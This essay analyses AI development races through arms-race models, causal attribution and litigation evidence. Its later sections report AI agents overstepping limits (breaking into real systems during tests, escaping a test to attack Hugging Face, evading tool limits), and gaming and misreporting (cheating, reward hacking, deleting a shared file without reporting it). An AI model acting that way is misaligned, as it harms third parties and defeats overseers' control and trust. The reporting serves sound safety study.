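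Two features of the preventive-war models support their doubts. Under Powell's condition, patient states never gain from a preventive war that would destroy half of what is at stake, however large the coming shift in power. Nuclear weapons make that much destruction easy to imagine, but this would not deter a leader who expected a cyberwar to stay limited and do little damage. In the models, leaders must also be able to forecast the shift in power. Moltke could name the years when Russia would finish its programme, but an AI project has no launch date that a rival's staff can identify in advance.

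The pre-1945 rates of escalation are a poor guide to a dispute between nuclear powers. The findings on rivalry and territory probably apply better, because the United States and China were already at odds over Taiwan before either worried much about AI. A war over Taiwan would not prove that the AI race had caused it, since the older rivalry could have produced both the race and the war.

### Racing to the precipice

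The second kind of catastrophe can happen without an attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of it, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

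Suppose there are n teams, nobody knows how capable any of them is, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

ε × se/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

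The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, if both took every precaution, there would be no disaster and each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cut its safety to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, it would win 59.5 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both cut safety until they reach s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. Neither can do better by becoming more careful on its own, since going back up to 0.6 would reduce its expected payoff to slightly less than 0.25.

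The result depends on how many teams there are, how much they mind losing, and what they know about one another. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

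Knowing each other's capabilities makes matters worse because teams can then tell when cutting corners would benefit them. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so it takes large risks when it is barely ahead.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name for e, since the teams need not dislike each other. A company that would lose most of its market to a competitor has a high e for purely commercial reasons.

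The percentages follow from the model's assumptions, a few of which are doubtful, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so all the danger comes from racing. In reality, a single careful developer might also build a misaligned system by mistake. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real team might cut its testing because it wrongly thought the system was safe. The model does show that choices that make sense for each team can lead to a disaster nobody wants.

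### Later models and an experiment

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies over the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, it would last 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would behave that way. The model therefore cannot confirm that companies are racing, but it can help show why they might.

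The companies go too fast because each wants to win the commercial prize and each bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to explain 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. But if each company first had to take account of all the danger it creates, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, leaving only 39 per cent of the reduction for the contest to explain. Neither cause has a single correct share, because the two multiply each other and the result depends on which is removed first.

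In this model, safety rules that don't limit speed lose some of their effect because companies use part of the added safety to go faster. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk under racing would fall only to 54 per cent. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before.

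Other models differ on how much the danger itself restrains developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would harm winner and loser alike and so gives a developer no reason to prefer coming second. This holds only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In Gan's model, a company that holds back lowers the total danger, and companies slow down a great deal once being faster no longer wins the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each pause or race at any time, and both may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself.

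*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the assumption that racing is a state's best policy whatever its rival does. It argues that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, and so may end up worse off than if it had held back. Much therefore depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence first.

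There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won the race would then suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

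The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was less robust and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the game cannot show whether people would gamble with everyone's safety. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models follow more extreme policies than people in the same game.

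### What carries over from arms races

Fear of being overtaken is the part of an arms race that carries over most easily to AI. It made Bethmann Hollweg more willing to risk war in 1914, and it may have made some players in the experiment less careful. In an AI company, it would affect much smaller decisions, such as whether to spend another month on tests.

A lead, however, has opposite effects on the risks of the two kinds of catastrophe. According to Niall Ferguson, the AI company Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In the version of the precipice model with public capabilities, a long lead is the safest situation because the leader has time for precautions. In the models of preventive war, the prospect of falling further behind gives the weaker side a reason to strike. A policy of staying well ahead could therefore make a careless release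 less likely and a war more likely. It would reduce the risk of a careless release only if the leader used its lead to improve safety and several American companies were not still racing one another.

Fearon traced some wars to what each side hides about its strength, so openness should help keep the peace. In the precipice model, however, openness makes the teams less careful. This is a reason to link openness to an agreement to slow down, but not to reject inspections, because companies that make such an agreement have to be able to check on one another.

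Wars also begin with a decision that someone can refuse to make, as Bismarck did in 1887. A developer whose system is misaligned may never knowingly face such a decision, because the fatal choice might be one of many ordinary product releases, and nobody would know at the time which one. Political control over the final step, which mattered so much in past arms races, would then offer less protection.

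Commercial motives are another large difference between the AI race and an arms race. Britain would have had little reason to build so many dreadnoughts without foreign navies to fight, but companies would sell AI even if there were only one country in the world. Gan's model contains no foreign state, and its companies still race. In Richardson's equations, the burden of paying for arms slows a race, whereas AI companies expect their spending to earn money. Costs will slow them only if investors lose confidence, and Ferguson calculates that $9 trillion of investment would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue a year to pay off.

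People also cut corners when they have no competitor. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. An AI developer with impatient investors could make the same mistake even if it had no competitors.

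Either kind of catastrophe could also lead to the other. Scharre warns that a military AI system fielded too early might malfunction and escalate a confrontation that neither government wanted. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that even a war between smaller states could push armies to deploy poorly controlled systems, though they consider this the most speculative part of their analysis.

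The biggest obstacle to applying the arms-race research to AI is the lack of cases. Sample had 31 wars to compare, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these models describe, with or without a race. That record is only slightly reassuring, because the systems people fear most would be more capable than any used so far. Until there are cases, the probabilities must rest on judgement. When Gan lowered the risk in the model from 75 to 25 per cent, the contest explained 44 per cent of the difference instead of 65, averaged over the two ways of calculating that share.

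## What it would take to blame an AI race

Gan could calculate how much of the danger came from the race because the model specified what the companies would do without one. Investigators of a real catastrophe would have only one event to study and incomplete records, and several parties would have a stake in the answer. An invented case shows what the investigators would need to find out.

A company plans to test a new AI system for twelve weeks before releasing it. A rival then announces that its own system will go on sale within a month, and the company cuts the testing to three weeks. The shorter tests do not reveal that the system is misaligned, and after its release it causes a catastrophe. The competition between the two companies is an underlying cause of the catastrophe, the decision to cut the tests is a proximate cause, and the rival's announcement is the trigger.

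### Four questions about one release

The catastrophe was possible because the company had already built a misaligned system when its rival made the announcement. Cutting the tests only made the company less likely to notice the misalignment. Competition could have contributed earlier if it had also led the company to hurry the training, but investigators would have to show that separately.

Competition is a much better explanation of why it happened when it did. Without the announcement, the company would have released the system nine weeks later, even if twelve weeks of tests had also missed the flaw. The delay might not have helped anyone unless another laboratory had published a way to detect the flaw in the meantime.

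How far the damage spread depends on how many people relied on the system and how easily they could switch it off. Customers who also feared falling behind might have put it in charge of payments or hospital records too soon. But a fault can also spread through a shared supplier without a race. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its AI, Claude, had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. All four took place in test environments that the same outside partner had built, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

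The executives who approved the new schedule are the obvious people to hold responsible, since the rival only announced a product. A government that let companies choose how long to test might share the blame.

### From 10 per cent to 4 per cent

Suppose that such a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe after the short test and a 4 per cent chance after the long one. The excess fraction, the share of the risk that would vanish without the supposed cause, is then

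(10 − 4) / 10 = 60 per cent

If extra testing never makes things worse, six out of ten catastrophes that follow a short test would not have happened after a long one. That 60 per cent is due to the short test, but all of it is due to the race only if the company would certainly have tested for twelve weeks if it had had no rival.

Perhaps the company was short of money and its finance director had already suggested three weeks. If q is the chance that it would have cut the tests anyway, the risk without the race is 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q per cent. The race's excess fraction is therefore 0.6 × (1 − q).

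| Chance that the company would have cut the tests anyway | Risk without the race | Share due to the short test | Share due to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 in 6 | 5% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 60% | 30% |
| Certain | 10% | 60% | 0% |

Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not made the difference, which means a probability above 50 per cent. The short test meets this standard. The race meets it only if there was less than a one in six chance that the company would have cut the tests anyway, which is hard to prove because the company never had to make that decision without a race.

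The shares in a row can add up to more than 100 per cent. Without the misalignment there would have been no catastrophe of this kind, so its share is 100 per cent, however large the shares of the short test and the race are.

### The evidence that would decide

Four kinds of evidence would help to replace these invented numbers with real ones.

| Evidence | What would implicate the race | What would point elsewhere |
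|---|---|---|
| Dated internal decisions | Managers changed the schedule within days of the announcement and gave it as their reason | Budget papers written before the announcement already assumed three weeks |
| The skipped tests | One of them reliably detects this flaw, and the company usually acted on such results | No available test detects the flaw, or managers had ignored similar warnings |
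| Developers under less pressure | They test for longer and release fewer misaligned systems | They cut the same corners |
| Earlier races that ended safely | Few did, or several came close to disaster | Many did, and something other than haste was new this time |

The date of the evidence matters most for estimating q. An email from the week of the announcement, like Count Lerchenfeld's letter from before the July crisis, would be better evidence than an executive's testimony two years later. Even the email could mislead, because a manager who mainly wanted to save money might have cited the rival as a reason colleagues would accept more easily.

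Some plaintiffs already allege such a sequence of events. The parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI denies causing the death.

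Others have since made the charge of haste more generally. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of going from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some private plaintiffs, announced new negligence suits against OpenAI on 16 October, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. It had already filed a dozen complaints against the company in California, many of which the courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding.

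These are allegations, and even if the states win, the judgments may reveal little about competition. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. A company can do that whether or not it is rushing, so a court could rule on the charge without asking why OpenAI released its models when it did.

### What the missing tests would have caught

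The 60 per cent is an average over many possible flaws. Once investigators know which flaw caused the catastrophe, they can make a better estimate for that flaw. Suppose one of the skipped tests finds this kind of flaw nine times out of ten, and the company acts on such a finding seven times out of ten. The chance that running the test would have prevented the catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. If the company never acted on such findings, the chance would be zero.

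Companies sometimes ignore accurate warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the company's training environments, which are tasks that a model practises while a program scores the results. The checks flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

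According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, so a pre-release test apparently never took place. To count this against the race, we would need to know why Anthropic withheld the model and what the institute would have found, and we can't learn either from the missing test.

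### Different rates of cheating in one industry

Developers under less pressure are hard to find, but one can at least compare those who are competing. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

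Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for 20 models. The table includes some of these results and others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
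| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these developers compete in the same market, yet the highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google made both and faces the same rivals with each. Competition therefore does not determine how a model behaves. A developer whose agents cheat in half their runs cannot say that the race left it no choice, because other developers in the race built agents that cheat far less often.

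However, the figures do not show that competition is harmless. If competition doubles every model's rate of cheating, the rates without it would run from 0.4 to 31.4 per cent, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest would be the same. Detecting the effect would require models from developers with no competitors, and the tracker has none.

Competition could even lower the rates. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete closely for customers, and businesses have good reason to prefer an agent that does not delete their files. But these models may instead cheat less because both companies have more money and more experienced staff.

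A tendency shared by all developers' models would not prove much about competition either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five leading models in an AISI study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. We would expect this if competition pushed every developer to take shortcuts, but the developers also use similar training methods, which could also explain it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) raises the possibility that several developers have reached a level of capability at which models start to break out of their limits. Competition may have brought them to that level sooner, but their models might have behaved the same way if the developers had reached it more slowly.

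A low score for cheating is not enough to predict how a model will behave in other settings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulated tests more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra is an earlier model in the same line as Gray Swan's best performer.

### The causes that Anthropic named

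Anthropic has published several accounts of its own models' misbehaviour, which show what a developer looks for when something goes wrong. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers less serious incidents than the break-ins. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

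*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains the causes of four unintended behaviors that Anthropic disclosed from evaluations of Claude models. In most of the incidents, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Training can accidentally teach this when it rewards a model for exploiting a loophole, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of the task descriptions also failed to specify what Claude was allowed to do.

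Park does not list competition as a cause, but one of the listed causes is closely related. Many of the incidents happened during tests of web searching, which developers normally run on the live internet. Anthropic had to do the same to compare its results with those of other models. A company with no rivals would have had less need to compare. But scientists also want comparable results, so the practice is weak evidence of a race.

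The August account of the break-ins is closer to the invented case. In July, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A month later, it also blamed its models for acting recklessly and explaining away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed, and admitted that by spring 2026 it had been producing these environments "faster than our systems could vet them".

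Anthropic tested part of this explanation. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce dangerous behaviour. It does not show how much the faulty environments contributed to the actual break-ins, because Anthropic deliberately chose 80 faulty ones for the experiment.

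To blame the race, one would also have to show that Anthropic was producing environments so quickly because of its rivals, which it did not say. The evidence on whether it could have gone slower is mixed. In February it threw away three days of training after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. So a leading company could slow part of its work during a race. But Anthropic also called for the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of pacing itself as soon as possible, which suggests that it did not think one company's restraint was enough. It has an interest in saying so, since a common limit would also hold back its rivals.

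The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the trouble to the supply chain for evaluations, in which outside firms test unguarded models under weak controls. That could happen in an industry without a race. Having rivals also helped bring the incidents to light. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company started its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

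### Earlier releases that did no harm

Most hurried releases of AI systems have caused no catastrophe, just as the land arms race of 1887–93 ended without a war. A company blamed for a catastrophe would certainly cite that record, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds. If each hurried release carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, five in a row would all end safely 59 per cent of the time. At a 4 per cent risk, they would do so 82 per cent of the time. Five safe releases therefore do little to distinguish a dangerous practice from a much safer one. Twenty would be more informative, since the chances of all of them ending safely are 12 and 44 per cent.

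Earlier systems were also less capable, so they may have been safe for reasons that no longer apply. Near misses would be more useful than a count of safe releases, because they show how the harm could have happened and how often luck prevented it.

### Blaming the race or blaming the developer

A company that blames the race can conveniently claim that its rival would have released something just as dangerous, much as European governments between the wars could blame the alliance system. Courts do not have to accept this excuse. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs carried no working radios, although hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time. He reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. The excuse is even weaker for AI developers because cheating rates vary widely, and some developers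 have done much better than others under the same pressure.

But punishing one developer can leave most of the danger in place. Suppose that the rival in the invented case also tests for only three weeks, and that the two systems' risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 per cent. If only the first company goes back to twelve weeks, the chance falls to 13.6 per cent, which removes 28 per cent of the risk. If both do, it falls to 7.8 per cent, which removes 59 per cent. A new chief executive at the first company would face the same rival and might make the same choice.

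People who favour blaming the developer have a good reply. If a court made one company pay for the harm its short test had caused, the others would notice and have a reason to test for longer, which would ease the pressure itself. This works for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but much less well for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns, and an executive may risk a disaster that would ruin the company either way.

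The two views disagree more about remedies than about causes. The shares in the worked example do not have to add up to 100 per cent, so showing that the race mattered would not make the executives' decision any less of a cause. They chose three weeks when they could have refused. Whether the pressure makes them less blameworthy depends on what they stood to lose by refusing, and the internal records might also contain evidence of that.

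### Who publishes the records

After 1918, governments chose which diplomatic papers to print, and historians who relied on those papers found the causes of the war mostly in diplomacy. AI developers now have similar control over the evidence. InternetUA notes that most public data on AI models' safety comes from the developers' own tests.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how this works even when a company co-operates. OpenAI let investigators led by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited METR's staff back and gave them a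 fuller set.

Outside requests can also help a company correct honest mistakes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models had done, and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Anthropic found that set only while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

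Transcripts mostly show how the models reasoned and what they did. They will not contain the message in which a manager shortened a test, just as the foreign ministries' files did not contain the general staffs' calculations. An inquiry based on transcripts will therefore tend to blame the model or the test environment, even if competition caused the flaws in both.

Lawsuits could provide the missing documents, because plaintiffs can ask a court to make a company hand over its internal messages. But the plaintiffs' lawyers will also be selective, looking for signs of haste and leaving out the weeks in which a company delayed a release to fix something. If the companies settle before trial, the public may never see most of what the lawyers found.
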